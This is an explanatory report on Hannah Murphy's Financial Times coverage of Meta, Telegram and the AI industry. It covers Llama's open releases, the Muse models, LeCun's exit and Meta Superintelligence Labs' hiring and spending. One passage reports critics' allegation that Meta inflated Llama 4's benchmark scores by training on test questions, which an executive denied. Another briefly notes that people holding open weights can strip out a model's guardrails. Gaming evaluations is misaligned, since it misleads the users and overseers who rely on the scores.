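# Hannah Murphy's Financial Times reporting on Meta, OpenAI and the AI industry

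## Who Hannah Murphy is and how her stories are sourced

Hannah Murphy is a British journalist who covers technology for the Financial Times (FT), the London business newspaper, from San Francisco. She writes mainly about the big social media companies and the people who run them, above all Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and X, which was Twitter until Elon Musk bought and renamed it. Both are now AI businesses too. Meta trains its own language models, the software behind chatbots, and Musk's AI company xAI bought X in March 2025 and runs its chatbot, Grok, there. As a result, Murphy, who began covering Facebook in 2019, now also writes about who builds, funds and controls AI.

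People who study how AI companies behave rely heavily on reporting like Murphy's because the companies publish so little about their internal decisions. In July 2025, when Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg was setting up a unit to pursue superintelligence (AI that surpasses human abilities), Murphy wrote that investors, "and even insiders", had little insight into its vision and budget. News stories fill some of that gap, but their reliability depends on where the reporter got the information, which varies a good deal from story to story.

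### From finance to Facebook

Murphy joined the FT in 2015 as a finance reporter in London and moved to San Francisco in January 2019. Roush (2019), in *FT's Facebook reporter switches to biotech, pharma beat*, announced her as the paper's new Facebook reporter, replacing Hannah Kuchler, who had covered the company for five and a half years. Before the move, Murphy had become known for covering financial services and cryptocurrencies. That work earned her a place in 2018 on MHP Group's *30 to Watch* list, which names 30 journalists under 30 each year.

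Murphy's financial training still shows in her reporting. Her best-known work outside her Meta coverage, a series on the messaging app Telegram, is largely about revenue, debt and a possible share listing. It won a 2024 Best in Business award from SABEW, the American association of business journalists. That year's judges came mostly from other news organisations, including CBS News, Fortune and The Information, according to SABEW's *Thanks to our 2024 Best in Business Judges!*. In 2025 she also won Tech Commentator of the Year at the UK Tech Awards. These prizes are decent evidence of her peers' respect, but rather poor evidence that any given sentence is true, since judges do not re-report the stories.

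Her literary agency, Aevitas Creative Management, describes her as leading the FT's social media coverage, in a biography that dates from 2025 or later. It is less certain whether she still does. In the summer of 2026 the paper advertised for a *San Francisco Correspondent* to "lead our coverage of Meta" and to follow X and TikTok as well, with applications due by 8 July. The advert does not mention Murphy or explain the vacancy, so it does not show that she has left.

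### A social media beat with AI in it

Murphy lists her subjects on Bluesky as X, Meta, TikTok and Telegram, "plus some AI, cyber and misinformation". An older biography on the website of HumanX, an AI conference, doesn't mention AI among her subjects. It describes her as covering Meta, Twitter, TikTok and YouTube, helping with cybersecurity, and writing about cryptocurrency where it overlaps with social media.

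Murphy comes to AI through companies she already knew, while other FT journalists hold the dedicated AI posts. Talking Biz News' *FT appoints Murgia as its artificial intelligence editor* describes a newly created post for Madhumita Murgia, covering the business, companies, policy and science of AI. *FT promotes Murgia to tech and AI news editor* (Roush, 2026) reports that the paper promoted her in November 2026 to oversee all its technology and AI news. Cristina Criddle, who shares several bylines with Murphy, is the FT's AI correspondent in San Francisco, according to a speaker's biography from the software company HubSpot.

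Her posts from the first half of 2025 give a fair idea of her coverage. In February she and two colleagues reported that Meta and other American companies, encouraged by the new Trump administration, were working to weaken the European Union's rules on AI and market dominance. In April she and Criddle wrote about advertising agencies that try to get their clients' brands into chatbots' answers, much as earlier consultants worked on Google rankings. In June she posted an FT scoop on a $300 million share sale that valued xAI at $113 billion. She also posted a piece about having her eyelashes done by an AI-powered robot, which she introduced as "some real journalism". Only one of her AI stories from those months, a May report with Criddle on Grok's strange answers about South Africa, is about how a model behaved when people used it.

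Murphy's stories bear on the conditions under which AI safety work happens: which executive has the final word, how much money is at stake, what a company is asking of regulators, and whether its staff feel able to object. A February 2025 FT analysis, which she introduced as "ours", found that employees afraid of layoffs had done little to protest as their leaders moved to the right. An AI company that relies on its staff to report safety concerns has a problem if they are scared, whatever its published safety policy. Murphy does not test models or assess whether a company's safety methods work.

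### What the evidence can carry

Fear among employees also affects how reporters get information. Much of what newspapers print about Meta's internal affairs comes from "people familiar with the matter", meaning sources whose identity the reporter knows but does not publish. Murphy seeks such sources publicly. Her profile lists contact details for Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and in a post to new followers she invited anyone who had worked for Zuckerberg or Musk to get in touch. The people who respond are unrepresentative of the workforce, since some are worried, some are angry, and some want to damage a rival.

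Such sources are much more reliable on events than on motives. If they report that an executive has resigned, the company will usually have confirmed the news or visibly failed to within weeks. In July 2025 Murphy reposted a summary of an FT story about the split between Musk and Linda Yaccarino, his chief executive at X. According to the summary, Musk felt that Yaccarino had not been transparent with him about where X stood with advertisers. He may have felt that, but a newspaper can learn it only from Musk or from somebody who claims to know his mind, and after a falling-out both camps have reasons to get their version into print first. Adding sources helps less than one might think if all of them heard about the same conversation from the same colleague.

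Documents are better on figures and wording because they were written for some purpose other than the news story, but what they prove depends on that purpose. In August 2025 Murphy reposted an FT report on a former Meta product manager who had told an employment tribunal that the company inflated an important advertising metric by nearly 20 per cent and bypassed Apple's privacy rules. A reader can be sure that the manager made these allegations in a setting where lying can be punished, but one side's evidence cannot settle whether they are true.

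An on-the-record interview puts a name to a claim, so anyone can hold the speaker to it later. It is also free publicity, and powerful people seldom agree to one unless they have something to promote. Company statements are the best available evidence of what a company is prepared to stand behind, but almost useless as evidence of what it is really thinking. A beat reporter can usefully remember these statements and compare them with what the company does later. Zuckerberg said in 2024 that he wanted Meta to be politically "neutral", and the company made political content less prominent in its apps. When Meta then gave $1 million to Donald Trump's inauguration fund, its first gift of the kind, Murphy put the two facts side by side in a post and let readers draw the conclusion.

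### Telegram's accounts

The Telegram series is unusual because Murphy obtained the founder's own account of the business and later published figures that readers can check it against. Telegram is a messaging app based in Dubai. Its founder, Pavel Durov, owns all of it and rarely speaks to the press.

Durov spoke to the FT in March 2024, in an interview that Murphy later described as hers. The Irish Times carried a version of the story, *Telegram hits 900m users and nears profitability as founder considers IPO* (2024). Durov said that Telegram had 900 million users, that advertising and premium subscriptions, which it had introduced two years earlier, were bringing in "hundreds of millions of dollars", and that it was close to making a profit. He was also considering an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares on a stock exchange, which gave him a strong reason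 to make Telegram sound healthy. Business Insider quoted his remark that a listing would "democratize access to Telegram's value" and reported his idea of reserving some shares for loyal users.

Five months later French police detained Durov when his private jet landed outside Paris. The authorities alleged that he had enabled and allowed crimes such as drug trafficking on the app.

Telegram has no outside shareholders, but it does borrow from bond investors, and people who lend money expect to see the books. In May 2025, as the company launched a $1.5 billion bond offering, Murphy reported its results for 2024. Fortune (2025) relayed the FT's figures the same day:

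| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $343 million | $1.4 billion |
| Profit or loss | loss of $173 million | profit of $540 million |

These numbers largely support Durov's claims. Revenue was in the "hundreds of millions", as he said. "Nearing profitability" was right as a forecast and, if anything, modest, since revenue quadrupled and the company moved well into profit within the year. But in the last full year before he spoke, Telegram lost about 50 cents for every dollar it took in, and nobody could have guessed a gap that large from the word "nearing". The financial accounts don't show how many users Telegram had, so the figure of 900 million still rests on Durov's word.

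The accounts also have limits, because Telegram prepared them and was showing them to people whose money it wanted. Still, a company that misleads bond buyers about its profits invites lawsuits, unlike one that flatters itself in an interview. Telegram also told investors that the French investigation could hinder an IPO, which is more credible than a boast because it hurts the company to admit it. It added that the case might be over within the year.

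The number of outlets carrying a story can overstate how well it is confirmed. The Irish Times, Business Insider and Fortune all published parts of the Telegram story, but all three took them from the FT. The same thing happens with nearly every scoop about Meta's AI work. Real confirmation has to come from a second newsroom with its own sources, the company itself, or the reported event taking place.

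### Meta's AI units and the man above them

Meta has reorganised its AI teams often. The oldest part is FAIR, a long-term research laboratory that the company founded in 2013 under the computer scientist Yann LeCun. Llama is Meta's family of large language models; researchers got the first version in February 2023, and the FT reported on the company's commercial plans for it later that year. Meta released Llama with open weights, meaning that it published the numbers the model learned in training so that outsiders could run the model on their own machines and adapt it. The company calls this "open source", though many programmers define the term more strictly. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's products or paid access. Since June 2025 all of Meta's AI teams have been part of Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), whose recruitment and early departures Murphy covered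 that summer. Within MSL, a small group called TBD Lab builds the most advanced models under Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. Zuckerberg says he wants this work to produce a "personal" superintelligence for each user.

Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes, so no board or investor can easily overrule him, and his character and politics matter to Meta's AI work in a way that most chief executives' would not. Murphy wrote about both in a cover story for the FT's magazine, *How Mark Zuckerberg unleashed his inner brawler*, published on 20 June 2025 after what she described as months of reporting and "my own attempt at a jiu jitsu class". The profile traces his change from the awkward founder whom liberal employees thought they knew into "Maga Mark", a muscular martial artist on good terms with Trump. In her post about it, Murphy asked whether this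 was political expediency, a midlife crisis or "who Zuck has been all along".

The FT took up the question again in its podcast *Tech Tonic*, where Murphy appeared with Katie Harbath, a former Facebook executive. In the *Trump's Tech Bros* episode, the FT asks whether Zuckerberg is doing whatever it takes to please the administration so that Meta comes out ahead in the AI race. By then, he had called Trump a "badass" and asked for more "masculine energy" in the workplace.

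This is the hardest kind of story to get right from the evidence, since it is entirely about motive. According to the magazine's summary line, the change shocked liberals at Meta, while Zuckerberg's closest allies say he was like this all along. Both groups may be honestly reporting what they saw. But the allies have the most to gain from their answer, because a conversion that looks tactical is worth much less to Trump than one that looks sincere. The shocked employees may never have known him well. The change could also be both expedient and sincere, since a man may hold a view for years and start voicing it when it becomes useful.

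Zuckerberg's actions are better evidence than people's accounts of whether his political change is real, but they take longer to judge. A tactical change should fade once the White House has nothing left to offer Meta, on AI rules in Europe or anything else, while a real one should survive a president who dislikes it. Neither situation had arisen by the time of the profile. The FT does not seem to have settled on an answer. Its 2026 job advert described Zuckerberg as having "reinvented himself politically", which is not how his allies described the change to Murphy.

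## Meta's Llama models: from open release to closed models

On 13 July 2023 the FT reported that Meta was about to release a commercial version of LLaMA, as the name was then spelled. Meta had released the original in February under a licence that allowed only academic research. Someone leaked it in March and programmers had been building on the copies since, but the licence still barred commercial use. The outlets that relayed the story credited the FT without naming its reporters, so Murphy's role in it is unconfirmed.

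The Financial Times story relied on three people familiar with the project, according to The Decoder's *Meta's new AI model aims to break the dominance of OpenAI*. SiliconANGLE's *Meta plans to release its AI model for commercial use* (2023) repeats more of the story's business case. It reports that release was "imminent" and that the model would be free at launch, though Meta might later charge companies for fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further on a customer's own data. A source with knowledge of the company's high-level strategy said, "The goal is to diminish the current dominance of OpenAI."

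Some of this was already public. Zuckerberg had announced that a new model was coming, and the previous Saturday LeCun had told a conference in France that open platforms would change the competition "in the coming weeks maybe". The anonymous sources added the price, the possible fees and the motive.

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July, free for research and commercial use, according to a report that day by Confino (2023), *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source*. The FT was therefore right about the timing, the launch price and the commercial licence. The Decoder's summary also described the model as generating images, which Llama 2 could not do, though that error may not have come from the FT. The claim about fees was too hedged for any launch to disprove.

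The licence gives some evidence about the motive. Robison (2023), in *Meta’s new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print*, found that any company with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask Meta for permission. Snapchat had 750 million, and forecasters expected TikTok to reach about 834 million that year. Meta counted users only in the calendar month before the release, so the clause covered companies that were already that large but not start-ups that grew past the threshold later.

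OpenAI was not one of them, since ChatGPT had only recently reached 100 million monthly users. Another clause banned using Llama 2 to improve other large language models. That would have bound OpenAI, but neither clause stopped it from selling chatbots. If Meta wanted to diminish OpenAI's dominance, as the FT's source said, its main way of doing so was through Llama 2's price.

### How a free model hurts companies that sell one

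A company like OpenAI spends heavily on training a model and has to charge customers more than the model costs to run to earn that money back. Once customers can download a model that is nearly as good, they pay only for the computers to run it. Those without computers can rent the model from hosting companies, which can undercut one another because none of them paid for the training. The seller of the closed model can then charge extra only for how much better its model is.

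Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Robison at the time that a capable free model would "make it harder for Google or OpenAI to compete on price". Meta gives up much less than they would by releasing a model for free, because it makes its money from advertising. PPC Land, a marketing trade site, reported in August 2026 that advertising had brought in $59.36 billion in a single quarter. Meta also gets free labour from outsiders, who improve the model and build tools that work with it. Time reported that by 2024 the strategy had put Meta's competitors under financial pressure.

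All this depends on the free model being close to the best. Nobody cuts prices to match a product that customers don't want.

Even OpenUK, a non-profit group that supported the release, accepted that Llama 2's restrictions kept it from being fully open source, according to ITPro's *Meta’s Llama 2 is the ‘first’ free ChatGPT competitor*. Nathan Lambert, then a research scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Robison that Llama 2 was still "far more open" than other recent releases of leading models.

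### Outside scrutiny and copies that nobody can recall

Meta argued at the launch that open release would make the models safer, because outside developers and researchers would "stress test" them and find faults its own staff had missed. Meta would learn from this work and fix the vulnerabilities. Outside testers had already tried to provoke Llama 2 into harmful behaviour, and its terms of use prohibited using it for crime or warfare. OpenAI had taken the opposite position that March, when Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that within a few years everyone would find it obvious that "open-sourcing AI is just not wise".

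Meta was right that researchers who have the weights can examine a model in ways that a paid service does not allow. But finding a flaw doesn't fix the copies already in circulation, and the leak of the first LLaMA had shown that Meta could not get a model back. Users of ordinary open-source software install security fixes because the flaws endanger them, but someone who wants a model's help with a crime has every reason to keep the unfixed version. People with the weights can also remove a model's guardrails, and the developer has little way of knowing who is using it for harm, as Tom's Guide's *Zuckerberg reveals Meta’s AI superintelligence breakthrough* explains.

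The case for open release gets weaker as models become capable of more harm, unless keeping them closed is dangerous too. In a 6,500-word letter published in August 2026, Zuckerberg argued that the most dangerous course would be for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. He wrote that if only one person had a superintelligence skilled at hacking, that person could break into everything, whereas if everyone had one, they would all use it to strengthen their defences. Before the letter's release, he told Axios that centralisation worried him more than "any of the specific risks others are talking about" (*Zuckerberg*, 2026).

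That is a reasonable argument about hacking, where defenders can repair their systems, but a poor one about biological weapons, because people cannot protect their bodies as quickly. Zuckerberg half concedes this in the letter, which calls for "additional humility" on biological and chemical risks and promises that Meta will adjust its strategy "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge". By then it would be too late to adjust the model that caused the harm, and Meta could only hold back the next one.

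Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, rejected the letter on broader grounds. He told Fortune (2026) that Meta's path led to "human replacement and disempowerment" and called on governments to bring about a pause in advanced AI development. His objection would also apply to a closed superintelligence.

The FT's reporting on Llama and its successors adds little to either side of this dispute. According to other outlets, its July 2023 story was about market share and fees. Around the same time, the paper ran a piece by Nick Clegg, then Meta's policy chief, against leaving the technology to a few large companies, but he was arguing his employer's side. No article that can be confirmed as Murphy's weighs the benefits of outside scrutiny against the fact that a released model can't be recalled.

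### Llama 4, Behemoth and the closed Muse Spark

In 2024 Zuckerberg was still writing that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future". Llama 4, released in April 2025, fell short of expectations and lagged behind models from OpenAI and Google. Critics accused Meta of manipulating its test results, in particular by training the model on the test questions. An executive who has since left said the claim about test questions was "simply not true and we would never do that", as Fortune recalled in July 2026. The denial did not cover other ways of inflating a score.

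Meta did not release a larger model, Behemoth, that spring or summer. By mid-2025 it had put the model on hold because it did not meet the company's quality standards, according to The Decoder's *Some Meta employees fear being sidelined as Zuckerberg reshuffles teams*, which drew partly on the FT. The FT reported that Meta, which had meant to make its rivals' products hard to sell, had begun to let its own teams use other companies' models. A former employee complained that Meta wanted to move quickly and its own models were the bottleneck.

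Zuckerberg's tone on openness had changed by July 2025 when, as Fortune (2025) noted, he wrote about the risks of superintelligence, a year after making an unqualified case for open release. By then he had reorganised the company's AI work under Alexandr Wang. The new organisation released its first model, Muse Spark, as a closed model on 8 April 2026. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called this a pivot from the earlier strategy. Meta planned to offer selected partners a private preview and said it might open later versions.

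The FT's story that week, which The Irish Times ran without a byline as *Meta builds AI version of Mark Zuckerberg to interact with staff*, described Muse Spark as a small, closed, "purpose-built" model for Meta's own products. It said the shares rose 7 per cent on the day. The word "closed" was its only mention of the change, and it did not explain why Meta had made it.

According to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*, Meta said it had kept the model closed for safety reasons. That may be true, but Meta had also just spent billions on researchers and had a business reason not to give their work to competitors. It opened the model after making it safer and once it had something better to keep for itself, so either safety or business could have been the main obstacle.

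### Open weights again, one model behind

Meta has released open weights twice since April 2026. The status of its main Muse models is as follows:

| Model | Released | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | closed |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | open |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | September 2026 | Meta would not say at launch whether it would open them |
| Muse Spark Open (version 1.2) | October 2026 | open, with limits on commercial use |
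| Muse Wonder | by October 2026 | closed |

Muse Glimmer, Meta's first open model in more than a year, is small. It has 30 billion parameters and runs on a personal computer with one consumer graphics card, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). Meta trained it partly on the output of the closed Muse Spark models, a technique called distillation.

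Zuckerberg published his letter on the same day and promised to also open Muse Spark 1.2, then the company's most advanced model on the market. He now also had Chinese rivals in mind, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, whose open models had come close to the best American ones. Nolan (2026) suggested in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* that Meta was also trying to reassure investors and regain momentum after falling short of OpenAI and Anthropic. A company in second or third place loses less revenue by giving its model away, since fewer people would have paid for it.

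Meta released the promised weights on 15 October. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, uses 42 billion at a time, and can run on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes extra safety training, added because the weights would be public, and reports that the model met the thresholds of Meta's own risk framework. Meta published detailed results with the weights but said that the full evaluation report would be "available soon". This order matters more for an open model than a closed one, because Meta cannot withdraw published weights if outside readers of the report find a serious problem.

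Zuckerberg has also said that Meta's independent board will approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether models meet them. That is better than no check, but he controls a majority of shareholder votes, so directors who blocked a release he wanted would depend on his goodwill to keep their seats.

By the time Meta made version 1.2 open, it was no longer the company's best model. Version 1.3 had been out for six weeks, and Meta was keeping a more advanced system, Muse Wonder, proprietary. Wang cited security and performance, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026). This fits poorly with Zuckerberg's letter of two months earlier, which warned about laboratories that keep powerful models for themselves. Meta could reply that it sells access to its closed models rather than hoarding them, but OpenAI and Anthropic also sell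 access to theirs.

Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, judged Muse Spark Open the strongest American open model "by quite some margin". He estimated that it and a new model from the start-up Reflection had roughly halved the gap with the best Chinese open models. Without those two, he counted more than 20 Chinese open models ahead of any Western one. Meta's free model therefore puts some pressure on prices, but the Chinese laboratories had already been putting more pressure on them for months.

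### LeCun's doubts about language models

In May 2024, while Meta was spending billions on Llama, its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, told the FT that large language models would never reason and plan as people do. He said they had a "very limited understanding of logic", no persistent memory and no grasp of the physical world, according to OODA Loop's *Meta AI chief says large language models will not reach human intelligence*. He also called them "intrinsically unsafe" because they answer accurately only if trained on the right data. He and about 500 staff at FAIR were instead working on "world models", systems that learn how the world behaves and predict what will happen next. He thought this might take ten years.

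On 11 November 2025 the FT reported, citing people familiar with the conversations, that LeCun had told colleagues he would leave to found a company around that idea. The outlets that relayed the interview and this later scoop name no FT reporter, so neither can be credited to Murphy. The scoop was correct, and LeCun was no longer Meta's chief AI scientist by January 2026.

LeCun's reasons for leaving are uncertain. *The rise of Yann LeCun* (Smith, 2025) pointed to the disagreement over language models and to the reorganisation, after which LeCun reported to Wang, then 28, instead of the chief product officer. Former employees had told Fortune that FAIR was "dying a slow death" as Meta favoured commercial teams. Any one of these could have led LeCun to leave, though he had held his view of language models for years without resigning over it.

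LeCun's 2024 claim about reasoning and planning is out of date. In Meta's own trials, Muse Spark Open fixed bugs and added features in an existing phone app, built the finished program, and edited video from start to finish in professional software. A system cannot do such work without planning, in any ordinary sense of the word, and better systems were available in late 2026. Meta built the model by extending language models, the course LeCun advised against, even if his defenders might say it is no longer a pure language model because it also handles images and operates other software.

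He has since narrowed his argument. In January 2026 he told the FT that language models were useful but a dead end for superintelligence because they were limited by language and did not understand the physical world, according to Storyboard18's *Godfather of AI Yann LeCun tells tech industry* (2026). He gave the New York Times a similar warning that month. This narrower argument is compatible with models writing excellent software.

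LeCun's low opinion of the technology also made open release easier to defend. SiliconANGLE's *Yann LeCun’s exit highlights tensions in Meta’s shifting AI strategy* (2025) quotes his 2024 post on X, which said that somebody needed "the beginning of a hint of a design" for a machine smarter than a house cat before anyone worried about controlling machines much smarter than people. If he was right, Meta could give its models away without much danger. Meta had stopped relying on that assumption by the time it kept Muse Wonder closed, partly for security.

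## Meta Superintelligence Labs: hiring, departures and cost

In April 2025, soon after Llama 4's poor reception, Mark Zuckerberg sent Alexandr Wang a WhatsApp message to ask for a call. Wang was then running Scale AI, which he had co-founded in 2016 and which pays contractors around the world to label the data that AI developers use to train their models. The two talked for about 44 minutes, and two days later Wang sent a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's position. His first point was that a laboratory doesn't need many people if they are good enough. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) takes this account from a podcast on which both men appeared in October 2026, when they had a new product to promote. They may have tidied the story up, but Meta did then hire a small number of very expensive people.

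### A stake in Scale and a new laboratory

On 12 June 2025 Scale announced that Meta was investing $14.35 billion in it, according to Scale's law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2025). Most news reports, including O'Brien's *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion* (2025) for the Associated Press, gave the figure as $14.3 billion. Meta received 49 per cent of the company but no votes, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). Wang left to work for Meta and kept a seat on Scale's board.

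Meta paid $14 billion for nearly half of Scale AI but got no say in running it, which would be strange unless it mainly wanted the people. Goldman (2025), in *Meta’s ‘superintelligence’ effort with Scale AI founder highlights its scramble*, explained that Microsoft, Amazon and Google had made similar deals to hire from the start-ups Inflection, Adept and Character AI. Antitrust regulators find such deals harder to block because they are not formally acquisitions. The deal had a downside for Scale, which also labelled data for Google and OpenAI. Both now had a reason to think twice before sending their training data to a company nearly half owned by Meta.

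Meta began recruiting researchers within weeks. Fortune (2025) pointed out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had been at least partly wrong to say that Meta was offering his staff $100 million and failing to get them. On 27 June Meta signed four OpenAI researchers, Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi, Shengjia Zhao and Hongyu Ren, according to Gurman and Wagner (2025) of Bloomberg, who cited unnamed people with knowledge of the hires.

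Zuckerberg confirmed the larger plan in a memo to staff on 30 June. He put all of Meta's AI teams into MSL, made Wang the company's first chief AI officer, and gave AI products to Nat Friedman, a former head of the code-hosting company GitHub. The memo also named 11 researchers Meta had hired from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet* (Goldman, 2025) is based on a copy of the memo, so the names are much better sourced than the salaries, which came from rumour. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said it felt as if someone were "breaking into our home", and OpenAI began to revise its pay.

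On 30 July, Murphy described Zuckerberg's aim as a "start-up-like unit", free of the bureaucracy of his $1.8 trillion company but funded by it. This arrangement explains why, as she wrote, investors and insiders could see little of the unit's vision or budget. Unlike a real start-up, which has to explain itself to investors whenever it needs more cash, MSL had to satisfy only Zuckerberg. Outsiders could not tell what it was spending on researchers and computers, let alone on safety testing.

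Her description of MSL as a start-up within the company soon fitted only one part of it, the much smaller TBD Lab. By 20 August Wang was overseeing thousands of engineers, scientists and product managers, and had just divided them into four groups for research, training, products and infrastructure (Goldman, 2025, *Meta wants to speed its race to ‘superintelligence’*). He told staff in an email published by Business Insider that reorganisations were disruptive but this one would bring "more velocity over the long term".

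### Early exits and Shengjia Zhao's threat to leave

Wired was the first to report that some of the new recruits had already left. Avi Verma and Ethan Knight spent less than a month at Meta before returning to OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Meta's superintelligence hires left for OpenAI after only a few weeks* (2025), which summarised Wired's story on 27 August. Chaya Nayak, who had worked on generative AI at Meta for years, was also leaving for OpenAI. Rishabh Agarwal, who had joined Meta that April, announced his departure on X.

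Christian reported in *The AI Researchers That Mark Zuckerberg Lured to Work for Him* that Meta had told Wired it was "normal" during intense recruiting for some people to stay in their current job rather than start a new one. That explains candidates who never arrive, but not Knight, who left TBD Lab weeks after joining it, as Meta spokesperson Dave Arnold later confirmed to The Verge. Arnold added that Verma and Agarwal had belonged to the wider superintelligence organisation, not to that core team. Agarwal's own post, however, said he had decided not to continue with "the new Superintelligence TBD lab". Perhaps he had been due to move there, or the boundary between the two was unclear to people inside the organisation.

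Murphy posted the FT's story on 29 August, two days after The Decoder's summary of Wired. Its headline referred to "swift exits and threats to leave". The main news was that Shengjia Zhao, a co-developer of ChatGPT and one of the four researchers Meta had signed in June, had threatened to return to OpenAI and had signed paperwork to do so. Meta then gave him the title of chief AI scientist. According to The Decoder, the FT attributed this to four people familiar with the matter. Gizmodo's *No Amount of Money Can Make People Want to Work for Zuck* gives the same account of Zhao, but both outlets were retelling the FT, so neither independently confirms it.

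Meta's reply is better evidence that Zhao signed papers to leave. Its spokesman Andy Stone said that Zhao had co-founded MSL and had been one of its leaders from the start, but did not deny the paperwork. Meta did deny the FT's report, in the same story, that Zuckerberg and Wang disagreed about how fast to push towards superintelligence. It called that "without basis in fact" and blamed "dramatic, navel-gazing busybodies". Since Meta was willing to deny one claim, its failure to deny the other makes it likely that the paperwork existed. It is harder to establish whether Meta chose the title to keep Zhao, because the company could have been planning to promote him anyway.

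Experienced staff left too. Bert Maher, who had spent twelve years at Meta and helped build PyTorch, software many AI developers use to train models, went to Anthropic. Tony Liu, who managed teams working on the hardware side of training, left after more than eight years, according to The National CIO Review's *Turnover Hits Meta’s New AI Division as Early Hires Exit*. The FT wrote in its summary line that Zuckerberg's "longtime acolytes" were being sidelined, and veterans might understandably resent colleagues who arrived in June on many times their pay.

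But Meta had been losing AI researchers for at least a year before it hired Wang. In June 2025, Goldman listed several, including three who had left to found a start-up and Boris Cherny, who went to Anthropic and created its programming tool, Claude Code. The early exits from MSL therefore show that very high pay had not solved an existing problem, but they do not show that Wang caused it.

The form of the pay may even have made leaving easier. Technology companies usually pay senior staff largely in shares that vest over several years, so anyone who leaves early forfeits a large sum. Meta and Google offered AI researchers faster schedules, under which some could turn their shares into cash within months, according to Fortune (2026). This helps to recruit people from start-ups whose shares may never be worth anything, but shares that have already vested give them no reason to stay. Axios'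 *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* found that researchers also care about access to computing power, influence over what their employer builds and freedom to choose their own technical approach. Meta could offer plenty of computing power, but influence and freedom depended on Wang and Zuckerberg.

### Job cuts and a "suffocating" boss

In October 2025, four months after the hiring spree began, Axios broke the news that Meta was cutting about 600 jobs from its AI organisation. Meta was still offering some researchers enormous contracts. Both policies fit Wang's earlier advice to Zuckerberg, in a memo, to rely on a few excellent people. LeCun decided to leave in November.

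The FT reported in December that Wang had told associates he found Zuckerberg's micromanagement "suffocating". Landymore, in *Zuckerberg Already Blowing Up Relationship With New Head of AI*, and NDTV's *Suffocating Management* (2025) relay the story without naming an FT reporter, so Murphy's involvement is unconfirmed. According to their accounts, some staff thought Wang, then 28, was out of his depth. People on Friedman's team were also frustrated because they thought Meta had rushed out Vibes, a feed of AI-generated videos, to get ahead of a similar OpenAI product.

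Wang's associates say he used the word "suffocating" in private. The account is second-hand, and he may have meant it seriously or just been venting about his boss. Other reporting suggests the pressure was real. Earlier that month, The New York Times had reported on a dispute between Wang and Chris Cox, a longtime Zuckerberg lieutenant. Cox wanted to use Facebook and Instagram to train the new model, while Wang wanted to concentrate on catching up with OpenAI and Google. The FT also quoted Zuckerberg saying on a podcast that a company that built too slowly would be "out of position" on the most important technology in history.

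Wang later recalled, Witman reported, that Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, took him aside "many times" at an executive gathering in Hawaii to warn him that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". The gathering was at the end of 2025, at about the time of the FT's story. Li's warnings make it easy to believe that Wang felt constrained, though they don't show whether Zuckerberg interfered too much.

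In the December story, people familiar with the matter told the FT that TBD Lab was aiming to release a new model, built from scratch, in the first quarter of 2026. Muse Spark came out on 8 April, eight days after the quarter ended. The FT's sources evidently knew the laboratory's plans, which gives some reason to trust their account of its quarrels, although they could still have exaggerated their grievances.

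Wang stayed at Meta after the quarrel. In October 2026 he and Zuckerberg drank Guinness together on the podcast *Cheeky Pint* and described their partnership warmly. Two executives would do that on a promotional podcast however they got on. Wang's continued employment is better evidence that the relationship was workable, though it doesn't show that he had been happy in it the previous December. A Wall Street Journal profile, published in Hebrew by Globes as *המיליארדר ההיפסטר שמאחורי סוכן ה–AI המצליח של מטא* (2026), credited him with bringing Meta back into the AI race but said he had caused resentment among its staff. The FT had been reporting similar discontent for more than a year.

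### Data centres, advertising and nervous investors

Most of the money went on computing, although the researchers' pay got most of the attention. The Decoder put the largest reported packages at $300 million over four years, or $75 million a year. Fifty people on those terms would cost less than $4 billion annually. Meta's capital spending on data centres, chips and other long-lived equipment was $72.2 billion in 2025. At that scale even salaries this high have some logic, since a researcher who made the equipment 0.1 per cent more productive would nearly cover a $75 million pay packet.

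In late June 2025 the FT reported that Meta was seeking $29 billion for data centres from private capital firms, which invest or lend money outside the public markets. Goldman mentioned the report in one sentence without naming the reporter, so it can't be credited to Murphy either. Data centres have to be paid for long before they earn anything, and outside investors let a company build more of them at once than its own cash would allow. That can make outside money useful even to a company like Meta, whose advertising business was then bringing in more than $40 billion every quarter.

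The cash did run short. Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, reported these results for the third quarter of 2026:

| | Third quarter 2025 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | $19.4 billion | $34.9 billion |
| Free cash flow | $10.6 billion | minus $2.1 billion |

Meta's free cash flow, the cash left from its business after capital spending, fell by $12.7 billion in a year. A $15.5 billion rise in capital spending, to 54% of revenue, more than accounts for the drop. Meta raised the lower end of its capital spending forecast for 2026, which is now $135 billion to $145 billion, about twice what it spent in 2025. It also said it would move money to AI from its loss-making virtual reality business and create a new class of shares.

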